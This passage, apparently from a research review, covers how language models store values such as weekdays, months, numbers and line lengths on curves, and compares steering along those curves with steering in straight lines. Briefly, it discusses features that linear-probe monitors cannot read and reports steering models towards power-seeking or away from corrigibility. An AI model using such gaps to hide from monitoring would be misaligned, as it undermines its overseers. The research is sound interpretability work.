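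The month circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, since a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical one to be 0. The circle is also far from being a mixture, because a straight line can pass through at most two of the twelve months.

Real activations rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned them into scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are purely statistical, so neither measures whether a model uses the feature.

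### Weekday and month circles in language models

To find irreducible features, Engels and colleagues used the dictionaries of directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Representing a circle with only two directions would keep both active almost all the time, which sparse autoencoders are trained to avoid. They tend to learn many directions spread around the circle instead. Because neighbouring directions are similar, Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time.

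In GPT-2, this method found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century, each in the correct order. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Most other high-scoring groups had no obvious interpretation, so it is unclear how common such features are.

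Next, they chose a task that might use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 and 10, so having a circle does not mean a model can calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues trained two linear probes to predict the cosine and sine of each day's angle on a circle. They then moved the activation of a word such as "Monday" to another day's position on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers of both models, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

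The circle from the sparse autoencoder, which was not trained on the task, worked nearly as well as probes that were. At layer 8 of Mistral, intervening on the circle changed the average difference between the scores of the original and target answers to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probes (lower is better). Applied to layer 6, the same circle still reached −2.32, while the layer-8 probes had almost no effect.

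They also moved the activation to points all over the plane, inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. This is why steering in a straight line can skip values. Along a line between nearly opposite days, the angle barely changes until close to the centre, then changes by almost 180 degrees over a short distance.

These experiments show that the models use the plane to identify the day or month, but they don't show how the models do the addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds in base 10 and then converts the sum back to a month.

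### Steering along the curve

Engels and colleagues moved activations directly to a target, so they did not compare different paths to it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They intervened only at the last token in layer 28 of 32.

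They first reduced the activations to their 64 main directions of variation and averaged them over all prompts with the same correct answer. Then they drew a smooth curve, called the activation manifold, through these averages. The curve is closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each prompt, they recorded the probability of every possible answer and the combined probability of all other tokens. They took the square root of each probability so that the ordinary distance between two of the resulting vectors measures how much the distributions differ. The output distributions for the seven weekdays also formed a loop, because the model gives most of its remaining probability to the days next to its top answer.

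With both curves in place, they ran three tests:

1. They measured the distance between every two values along the output curve, and correlated it with the distance along the activation curve and with the straight-line distance between activations.
2. They moved the activation from one value to another in 50 steps, along the curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve.
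3. They worked backwards from outputs to activations. They chose a path along the output curve, then optimised a path of activations to produce those outputs, starting from a straight line. The question was whether the result would bend towards the activation curve.

The score in the second test is the sum, over the 50 steps, of the distance −log Σᵢ√(pᵢqᵢ), where p is the model's output and q is the nearest distribution on the output curve. Lower scores mean more natural outputs. The third test uses an R² that would be 1 if a path lay exactly on the activation curve.

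| Task | Distance correlation, curve (straight) | Naturalness score, curve (straight) | R², optimised path (straight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 (0.89) | 0.34 (0.93) | 0.77 (0.42) |
| Months | 0.89 (0.53) | 0.36 (1.09) | 0.75 (0.32) |
| Letters | 0.999 (0.71) | 2.42 (6.95) | 0.78 (0.23) |
| Ages | 0.999 (0.36) | 5.21 (13.49) | 0.47 (0.24) |

Steering along the curve did better than steering in a straight line in every comparison. It moved probability steadily from each value to the next. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between values that are not neighbours, and near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single value.

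The distance correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look, because Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the letters and ages when they fitted the curves. If neighbouring values are about equally far apart, the distance along either curve is roughly proportional to the number of steps between two values, whatever its shape. The low straight-line correlation for ages is more informative, because it means the activations for very different ages can be close together.

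The naturalness scores are better evidence because they come from interventions, but the effect is larger for ages than for weekdays. The scores can be converted to an overlap, Σᵢ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 1 when two distributions are identical. Averaged over the 50 steps, the weekday scores correspond to an overlap of about 0.98 on the straight path and 0.99 on the curve. For ages, the figures are about 0.76 and 0.90. The score does not penalise skipped values, since a path that jumps from Monday to Friday can stay close to the output curve, so the evidence for skipping comes from the plotted paths.

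Straight steering also replaced the whole activation, which could have erased other useful information, while steering along the curve changed only the activation's 64 main components. This difference might explain part of the gap for months and ages. It should not matter for weekdays and letters, because those tasks had only 49 and 48 prompts, and 64 components can capture every difference between so few activations.

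The third test has a similar complication, because the optimisation for every task except weekdays included a small penalty on changes in the activation's length. A straight line across a circle gets closer to the centre, so the penalty may have pushed the path outwards. But the weekday path had no such penalty and fitted the curve about as well as the paths for months and letters.

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a long random walk across it. The averages for the 25 words formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted position along one axis of the grid and barely changed it along the other. The model must have built this geometry from the prompt, since nothing in its training data would have placed these words on a grid.

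A curve through averages is not always the best path, and Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that fitting one requires labelled examples and a known order. They instead trained an encoder on the distances between outputs and used it to choose paths on the same four tasks. This improved the naturalness score by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months, but made it worse for letters and ages.

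### Is there anything between two weekdays?

A smooth curve through the averages for the seven days also contains infinitely many points between them. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that these points are meaningful. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" was slightly closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" was, which suggests that the circle may represent continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B and found little support for it. They also saw shifts of at most 6.3 degrees with the time of day, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring weekdays. But phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation of "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by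 less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the circle made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign of the push.

The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw also depended on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at layer 2, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. They conclude that the model represents seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They note that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour could behave differently.

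This weakens the claim that every point on the curve has a meaning, but the argument against straight steering still holds. The months example needs only twelve separate points. A path from Tuesday to Friday by way of Wednesday and Thursday still has to pass near those two days.

Points inside the circle may also have a meaning. Using prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", Gupta and colleagues found that greater uncertainty moved activations towards the centre, while they stayed aligned with one of the two days. In the months example, shrinking an activation also brings the probabilities closer together. A straight path across the circle may therefore pass through states that resemble real uncertainty, which might be natural for other prompts even though they are unnatural for a simple sum with one correct answer.

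### Beliefs about a normal distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a continuous quantity. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The activations therefore contain an estimate of the distribution's mean and standard deviation, which Sarfati and colleagues call a belief.

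With the standard deviation held at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth curve. Linear probes distinguished nine means along this curve with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along, because the best direction for telling means apart changed along the curve.

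The steering experiment started with last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300. The model's output then had a mean of about 500, as intended, but its standard deviation was far above 100. Steering along the curve to the same mean kept the standard deviation close to 100. An independent reproduction found the same difference between the two paths. Even with the original code, it could not match another result on how well a probe for one mean can be estimated from probes for neighbouring means.

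The wider spread is more surprising than it seems. If we ignore the final rescaling, scores at the last layer are linear in the activation, so halfway along the straight line each number's score is the average of its scores at the two ends. If the outputs were exactly normal, the scores would be −(x − 300)²/(2·100²) and −(x − 700)²/(2·100²), up to constants, and their average would be

−(x − 500)²/(2·100²) + constant

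This is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so straight steering would work perfectly. The extra spread must come from something else. A likely cause is that the model gives numbers far from the mean more probability than a normal distribution would, which makes the average flatter. The final rescaling probably doesn't explain it, because the midpoint between two activations of equal length is shorter than either, and rescaling it would enlarge the scores and narrow the distribution.

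The effect of steering in a straight line therefore depends on both the curve in activation space and which of its bends affect the output.

Sarfati and colleagues also tried to improve steering with probes. A fixed direction, computed from the probes for 300 and 700, also increased the spread. A direction that changed gradually with the mean kept the spread stable, but only between about 300 and 500. They also found that adding the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new standard deviation did not give the activation for both changes together.

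### Curved steering for broader behaviours

Weekdays, ages and means are unusually convenient to study because their values have a known order and appear directly in the output. Whether traits such as honesty or a desire for power lie on curves is much less clear. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a method that allows for such curves. It applies principal component analysis to products of up to two or three activation coordinates, instead of to the coordinates themselves. It then takes a straight step between the class averages in this new space and approximately converts the result back into an activation. In activation space, the step usually becomes a curved path whose direction and length depend on the starting point.

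Raval and colleagues compared this curved method with difference-in-means steering, which moves in a straight line, on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, using four behaviours and four emotional or stylistic traits. The curved method won 10 of the 16 comparisons, tied one and lost five. In Llama, it raised the probability of choosing power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the straight method. For rudeness in the same model, it raised a judge's score by 26 points out of 100, while the straight method raised it by 86. The most lopsided result was for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Phi, where the increase was 93 points with the curved method and 2 with the straight one. In Llama, the straight method was slightly better for corrigibility.

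These gains don't show that the traits lie on curves, because the curved method also adjusts the size of the push for each activation. That alone could help, since the effect of a fixed push varies with context.

Raval and colleagues offer separate evidence of curvature from an autoencoder that compresses activations into fewer dimensions. They divided the length of the shortest path between two compressed points, measured after decoding, by the straight-line distance between those points. The ratio was often well above 1, which they interpret as rejecting linearity. But a decoder that stretched a flat space by a factor of five would give a ratio of 5. A stronger test would check whether intermediate degrees of a trait lie off the straight line between its extremes.

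### What a single direction can still do

Steering in a straight line is enough to switch a model from one known value to another. In the months example, if we start at January and add the difference between July and January, we land exactly on July, where the arc also ends.

Adding a fixed vector is no longer enough when the starting value varies. Suppose we always add (−2, 0), the vector that turns January into July. Starting from April, we reach (−2, 1), which is 27 degrees from July and only 3 degrees from June, so the model answers "June". To make July the top answer from April, the vector must be at least 3.7 long. A very large vector towards July works from every starting month, but it produces activations much longer than any natural one and offers no control over the values in between.

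Linear methods still mostly work if we replace the single direction with a plane. Two linear probes can read the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the angle those coordinates give identifies the month. Replacing both coordinates at once can switch the model to any other month. Multiplying by the matrix for a 30-degree rotation moves every month to the next, so "one month later" is also a linear operation in the plane, though not the addition of a fixed vector. Engels and colleagues therefore call their circles linear in one sense, because they lie in a small linear subspace, and non-linear in another, because that subspace has more than one dimension.

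Finding a linear subspace that contains a feature's values is more informative when the subspace is small. Any twelve points fit into a flat space of eleven dimensions, so finding such a space for the twelve months would not by itself reveal anything about the model. It would be informative if the months fit into two dimensions in calendar order, or if changing those two coordinates changed the model's answer, because neither is guaranteed.

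## How do language models compute with numbers and counts stored on curves?

When the months are stored on a circle, a fixed rotation moves each month to the next. Adding two numbers, such as 27 and 36, is harder because both can vary, so the model has to rotate one by an amount that depends on the other.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of them correctly, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

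They first ran GPT-J on the integers from 0 to 360 and took a Fourier transform of the activations after the first layer, which splits them into waves over the integers. The strongest fast waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 tracks the last digit, and one with period 2 tracks whether a number is even. For numbers below 100, the main direction of variation also rose roughly in a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation for a number a as

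h_a = C·B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The columns of the matrix C are directions in activation space, which they fitted by regression. A line plus one circle makes an ordinary helix, shaped like a spiral staircase. Here four circles share one line. The activation is still a sum of directions, but most of the features are sines and cosines of the number instead of the number itself.

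To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum a′ + b and replaced the activation at a′ with the formula's value for a different number, a. They measured how much the score of the correct answer to a + b rose. For comparison, they patched in the real activation for a, its top nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a degree-nine polynomial in a. The table gives the rise at each method's best layer, as a percentage of the rise from the real activation. The rise from the real activation was itself small for a mod 2.

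| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix came close to the real activation and did better than the principal components. The line contributed little. The polynomial is also a curve, so curvature alone isn't enough to match the activation. A polynomial of degree nine can turn at most eight times, so it can't follow a wave that repeats ten or more times between 0 and 99. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, which suggests that the helix's success isn't just due to a formula flexible enough to fit anything. But the helix did worse than the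 principal components on division, multiplication and the simple equation, so GPT-J's representation of numbers probably contains something the formula misses.

### From two helices to a sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps, which they call the Clock algorithm:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
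3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

For the third step, they suggest that the model uses the angle-addition identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Take 27 + 36. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 27 sits at 252 degrees and 36 at 216 degrees, leaving out full turns. Their coordinates are (−0.31, −0.95) and (−0.81, −0.59). The identities give

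cos: (−0.31)(−0.81) − (−0.95)(−0.59) = 0.25 − 0.56 = −0.31

sin: (−0.95)(−0.81) + (−0.31)(−0.59) = 0.77 + 0.18 = 0.95

This point lies at 108 degrees, or three units, so the answer ends in 3. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees. The angles 97.2 and 129.6 add up to 226.8, which is 63 units. A little noise could turn this into 62 or 64, but the circle with period 10 rules those out because it shows that the answer ends in 3. The numbers 63 and 163 have the same position on all four circles and differ only in their positions on the line.

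The identities multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. No linear map of the two helices can compute these products, so this step would need the non-linear part of the MLPs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found good evidence that the MLPs work with these waves. When they fixed all but about 1% of GPT-J's neurons at their average values, the model still solved 80% of the prompts. The inputs to the remaining neurons rose and fell with the same four periods, and replacing these inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance. GPT-J's errors are also consistent with this method, since about 74% of its wrong numbers were off by exactly 10, which leaves the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that failures to carry were responsible. But they could not isolate the multiplication itself, so the model's use of the identities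 remains a hypothesis. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which may use other methods as well.

Feucht and colleagues strengthened the case for Llama by training probes for the sines and cosines only on addition problems, then steering with them at layer 18 to change the model's answers to questions about cyclic concepts such as months. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) suggests that this may not hold for every model. It ranked the directions DAS had found for numbers by how closely they matched the visible waves. The best-matching directions accounted for most of the causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only a minority of it in Gemma 4 12B. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) adds that number embeddings can contain waves without the numbers being geometrically separable.

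### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In one of the paper's prompts, the lines hold 50 characters, the current line already has 42, and the next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needs ten. The model correctly predicts a newline, even though tokens vary in length and aren't labeled with their character counts.

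Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on the activations after an early layer predicted the number of characters in the current line with an R² of 0.985. Despite this close fit, the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than lying along a single direction, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance.

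The model stores the line width on a similar curve, at the newline tokens. To determine whether the line is nearly full, it has to compare this width with the line's current length. To score an earlier token, an attention head multiplies that token's activation by one matrix and the current token's activation by another, then takes the dot product. In some heads, these matrices rotate one curve relative to the other.

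A simplified version shows why this works. Put both quantities on a circle at 2 degrees per character, and let i be the current count and k the line width. A head that rotates the count by 16 degrees gives the newline the score

cos(2k − 2i − 16), with angles in degrees

The dot product between the representations of the current character count i and the line width k is largest when k − i = 8, so the head attends most to the newline when eight characters remain, whether the line width is 50 or 120 characters. If each quantity were represented along only one direction, the dot product would be proportional to i·k, which grows with both and has no peak at a particular difference.

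The weights of the real heads match this description. In the residual stream, probe directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and the similarity was highest between equal counts and widths. After applying the matrices of one such head, the similarity was close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width.

The model uses several heads with different offsets because one head's output can be nearly the same for 5 remaining characters as for 17. The heads' summed output traces a curve in about two dimensions that separates all the values. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next token lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. The computation on curves therefore ends in a linearly separable feature, since a flat boundary can separate tokens that fit on the line from tokens that don't. On real text, this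 boundary predicted newlines with an AUROC of 0.91.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account in several ways:

- Setting the count's subspace to zero in one early layer substantially increased the model's loss only when the next token was a newline.
- In the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.
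- Removing or replacing the two-dimensional representation of the remaining characters had similar effects.
- They inserted "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attended to these characters, and the model's newline prediction was disrupted. Most of the 180 character pairs that they tried had a milder effect.

These interventions show that the model uses the subspaces. They are weaker evidence that it depends on the curve, because Gurnee and colleagues substituted only counts taken from the curve and did not test a push along a single direction. The best evidence for the curve's role is the rotation in the attention heads' weights.

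### What a curve can do that a line can't

Besides allowing rotations, a curve can keep many values apart in a small space. If a model stores the numbers from 0 to 99 on a line from −1 to 1, neighbours are only 0.02 apart, and a little noise is enough to mix them up. Adding a circle of radius 1 with period 10 puts neighbours at least 0.62 apart, and numbers that share a place on the circle are at least 0.2 apart along the line. The two extra dimensions therefore make the smallest gap ten times larger. The model could make the line longer instead, but transformers rescale activations before each layer, which squeezes together points that are far out on a line.

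To estimate how much precision addition needs, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, with an R² of 0.997, and used it to add. For sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. Even such a good fit leaves a typical error of about 1.6 on numbers from 0 to 99, but an exact answer needs an error below 0.5.

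Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a further reason. Suppose the activations for a value z trace the curve

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

where the u's are directions and the f's are functions of z. A neuron in the next layer starts with a weighted sum w·φ(z), which is always a weighted sum of f₁ to f_d. On a line, the only such function is z itself, so a neuron can't respond to all even numbers. On the helix it can, because cos(πa) is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. A curve that bends through more dimensions lets the next layer read more functions in one step, at the cost of space for other features.

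These reasons explain why a curve would be useful, but they don't show that models learn curves because of them. Some of the same shapes also appear in models that do no arithmetic.

### How text statistics produce curves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived circles and curves for word embeddings, which models learn from how often words occur near each other. If P_ij is how often words i and j occur together and P_i is how often word i occurs, these models approximately learn the main eigenvectors of the matrix

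M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

For months, this number depends almost entirely on the time between them: January and February occur together about as much more than chance as June and July do. So M_ij = C(i − j) for some function C. Multiplying such a matrix by a wave that fits the year gives back the same wave, scaled by some number λ:

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(kj) = λ cos(ki)

The eigenvectors are therefore sines and cosines. The lowest-frequency pair has the largest eigenvalues, which puts the months on a circle, and the higher-frequency waves add ripples. A sequence with two ends, such as years, forms an open curve with ripples.

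This also explains how a linear probe can accurately predict values stored on a curve. A Fourier series can approximate a steadily rising line by adding waves, and a probe can do the same with the coordinates of the curve. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced values, the probe's mean squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r when it uses the top r components. The probe for character counts may have worked this way, so its high R² is not evidence that the counts lie on a line.

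When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" carry enough information about the season. The experiment left out "May", which has other meanings. The proofs cover only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also matched activations in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, such as those between musical chords.

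*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found the months arranged in a circle in an even simpler model, a small network trained to compress lists of which words appear in a passage. When the network had few dimensions, words that often occur together got overlapping directions. The resulting interference from superposition was useful, because "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". With more dimensions, the months moved towards orthogonal directions and the circle disappeared.

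But Prieto and colleagues also found geometry that no such correlation could explain. They trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, showing it each pair of cities only once. The network learned a map of the cities in its embeddings. Keeping only the map coordinates reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. A network trained on modular addition learned circles and gave similar results.

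A curve can come from the statistics of the text or from what a task requires, and its shape alone isn't enough to tell which. The weekday circle in GPT-2 seems to come from the statistics, since GPT-2 can hardly do weekday arithmetic. The character-count curve more likely comes from the task, since the text never states the counts.

### Are years on a line or on a curve?

Years are a harder case because the evidence seems mixed. Lee and colleagues list the release dates of books among the features with a linear representation, and Heinzerling and Inui shifted a model's answers about birth years by moving its activations along one direction. But Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2 small stores the years of the 20th century along a curve, in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99) and with recent years further apart.

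Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for such a curve in Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. An ordinary probe has to predict the year. Modell's probe also chooses which function of the year to predict, by minimising the average of

(f(year) − w·h − b)²

over f, w and b together. The function f must have mean 0 and variance 1, and the method penalises large weights and functions that bend sharply. It then finds the next most readable function that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. A regression finds the direction that belongs to each function, and adding these up gives the curve.

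In every layer, the most readable function was almost exactly the year itself, so earlier linear probes had found something real. But the activations also contained other functions of the year. In layer 16, combinations of the first five functions roughly separated the decades.

To steer the model's release-year answers, Modell fitted a curve in three dimensions at each layer, multiplied the curve's vector for a target year by 100, and added the result at the last token of a title. This made the model more likely to give a release year within two years of the target. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14, varied with the target year, and disappeared by layer 20.

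This shows that different directions within the three dimensions lead to different years. The vector for a year is the average shift in activations that goes with that year, so a push 100 times as large ends up far from the curve and isn't quite steering along it. It resembles the very large push towards July in the months example, which works from any starting month. Modell also didn't compare the curve with a single direction.

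The two findings don't conflict. Heinzerling and Inui claim only that the representation is monotonic, meaning that values keep their order along the direction, which is possible on an open curve but not on a closed circle. If the first function is nearly the year itself, pushing along its direction makes the year later but leaves the other functions at their old values. Later layers then receive partly contradictory information, such as a later year combined with function values that match an earlier decade. We would expect the answers to move in the right direction but by irregular amounts, as Heinzerling and Inui observed.

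Both studies therefore most likely found the same kind of object, which one direction describes more coarsely than the curve does. This is an inference, because birth years and release years may not share the same directions. A direct test would steer the same prompts along the line and along the curve, with pushes no larger than the natural differences between years, and compare how close the answers come to the target.

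## Can a model use a feature that no linear probe can read?

When a feature's values lie on a curve, steering in a straight line can fail, but linear probes can still read the values. A feature that a model uses but no linear probe can read would be a more serious problem, because a monitor built on linear probes would miss it. To show such a feature exists, a researcher needs an intervention that changes the output and a reason to think every linear probe fails, including those nobody has trained.

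### Function vectors and the logit lens

A function vector is a steering vector that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built each one by averaging the last-token activations over 15 prompts with correct demonstrations, then subtracting the average over 15 prompts without them. Adding the vector to the activation for a bare prompt, such as "The capital of France is", can make the model answer correctly.

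Nadaf tested 12 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and first letters. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. For each of the 72 pairs of task and model, Nadaf compared how well steering worked with how well the logit lens could read the answer from the unsteered model. The logit lens, which Billa used to predict steering, applies the model's final output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. For most tasks, the logit lens counted as successful if the answer's first token was among its top ten tokens in more than 10% of cases at some layer. Steering counted as successful if its accuracy was above 10%.

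Nadaf expected to find many answers that the lens could read but steering could not produce. The opposite was more common:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not read the answer | 10 | 1 |

One of the largest gaps was for capitals in the base Llama model. Steering at layer 4 of 32 reached 88% accuracy, while the lens did not exceed 5.6% at any layer.

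The lens might fail only because earlier layers use different coordinates from the last one. To check this, Nadaf fitted a tuned lens, which corrects the activation before applying the output matrix, in this case by rescaling and shifting each coordinate separately. It closed only 1 of 14 gaps, raising first-letter accuracy in the instruction-tuned Llama from 4.7% to 12.8%. Nadaf does not explain in the main text why this test had 14 gaps when the table has ten.

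These results don't show that every linear probe fails, because the logit lens reads only along the fixed directions of the output tokens. Suppose the direction for "Paris" is (1, 0), but an early layer stores the answer along (0, 1). The lens can't detect the answer, even if the coordinates are rescaled, because rescaling can't rotate (0, 1) into (1, 0). A trained linear probe would read the answer perfectly because it can learn the direction (0, 1).

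Nadaf also trained small neural networks as probes and compared them with control tasks. The probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the probe scored 91.2%, compared with 34.6% for its control and 8.1% for the logit lens. Nadaf concludes that the models encode this information non-linearly, but the comparison does not include a trained linear probe, which might have done just as well.

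The other five cases are also weak evidence. Three concern the colours of objects. There are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most answers whatever the object is, and probes trained on shuffled labels did at least as well as probes trained on real ones. This test therefore can't detect information about colour even if it is there. The remaining two had fewer than 90 words each, so the probes may have had too little data.

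A more basic problem is that the lens tests for a different feature from the one the vector adds. The function vector probably encodes an instruction, such as "name the capital", whereas the lens tests for an answer, such as "Paris". Nadaf also interprets the vectors as instructions, because applying the output matrix to them gives mostly unrelated tokens. If so, it isn't surprising that the lens doesn't find the answer in the unsteered model, which may not be doing the task at all. A fairer test would be to try to read the instruction with a linear probe. This may well be easy, since by construction inputs with and without demonstrations differ on average along the function vector.

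The two scores also use different criteria. Steering usually counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens counted as correct only if it identified the answer's first token as the very next token. Taken literally, the steering rule means a model could pass the first-letter task by repeating the word, which contains its first letter. This difference may explain a strange result for capitals in the base Llama model. Even with the function vector added, the lens identified the right token in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. At the last layer, the logit lens is the same as the model's ordinary next-token prediction. If the measurement covered that layer, most of the correct answers must have appeared in a place or form that the lens score did not count.

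Nadaf's results differ from those of Billa, who found that the lens predicted steering success well, because they tested different kinds of vector. Each of Billa's vectors pushed the model towards a single answer. Such a vector works best when it already points towards that answer's token, which is close to what the lens measures. In Gemma 2 2B, these vectors worked only in late layers, around layer 22 of 26. A function vector works much earlier, and later layers combine it with the input to compute a different answer for each country.

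The lens therefore seems to predict steering towards a fixed answer, but not steering towards a task. Billa's broader rule is that difference-in-means steering fails when the information is present but the lens can't read it. Function vectors are also differences in means, and they don't fit this rule. One of Billa's own examples also counts against it. In Llama 3.2 1B, steering refusal worked at the middle layer, where the two classes were almost perfectly separable along the steering direction.

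### How many features can linear probes read at once?

Superposition is a stronger reason to expect features that no linear probe can read. Suppose a model stores m features along fixed directions in d dimensions, and at most k of them are active at once. Garg and colleagues ask how large d must be for a decoder to recover every feature.

If the decoder may be non-linear, the answer comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. About

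d ≈ k log(m/k)

dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. Many combinations of feature values could have produced a given activation h, and the decoder picks the one with the smallest total size:

minimise Σ|zᵢ| subject to Σ zᵢaᵢ = h

For example, suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the third is active, with a value of 1. The activation is then (0.6, 0.8). A linear probe along (1, 0) reads 0.6 for the first feature, even though that feature is absent. The non-linear decoder picks the combination of features that produces the activation with the smallest total value. The first two features would need values of 0.6 and 0.8, a total of 1.4, while the third needs a value of only 1, so the decoder correctly picks the third.

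For linear probes, Garg and colleagues require every reading to be within ε of the true value, for every combination of at most k active features with values between −1 and 1. They prove that the necessary number of dimensions lies between

(k²/log k) · log(m/k) and k² log m

up to factors that depend on ε. The main difference is that d now grows roughly with the square of k.

The upper bound comes from using each feature's own direction as its probe. The reading then includes interference from up to k other features, so each may contribute at most ε/k. Fitting m directions so that no two have a dot product above μ takes about (log m)/μ² dimensions. Setting μ = ε/k gives about (k² log m)/ε² dimensions.

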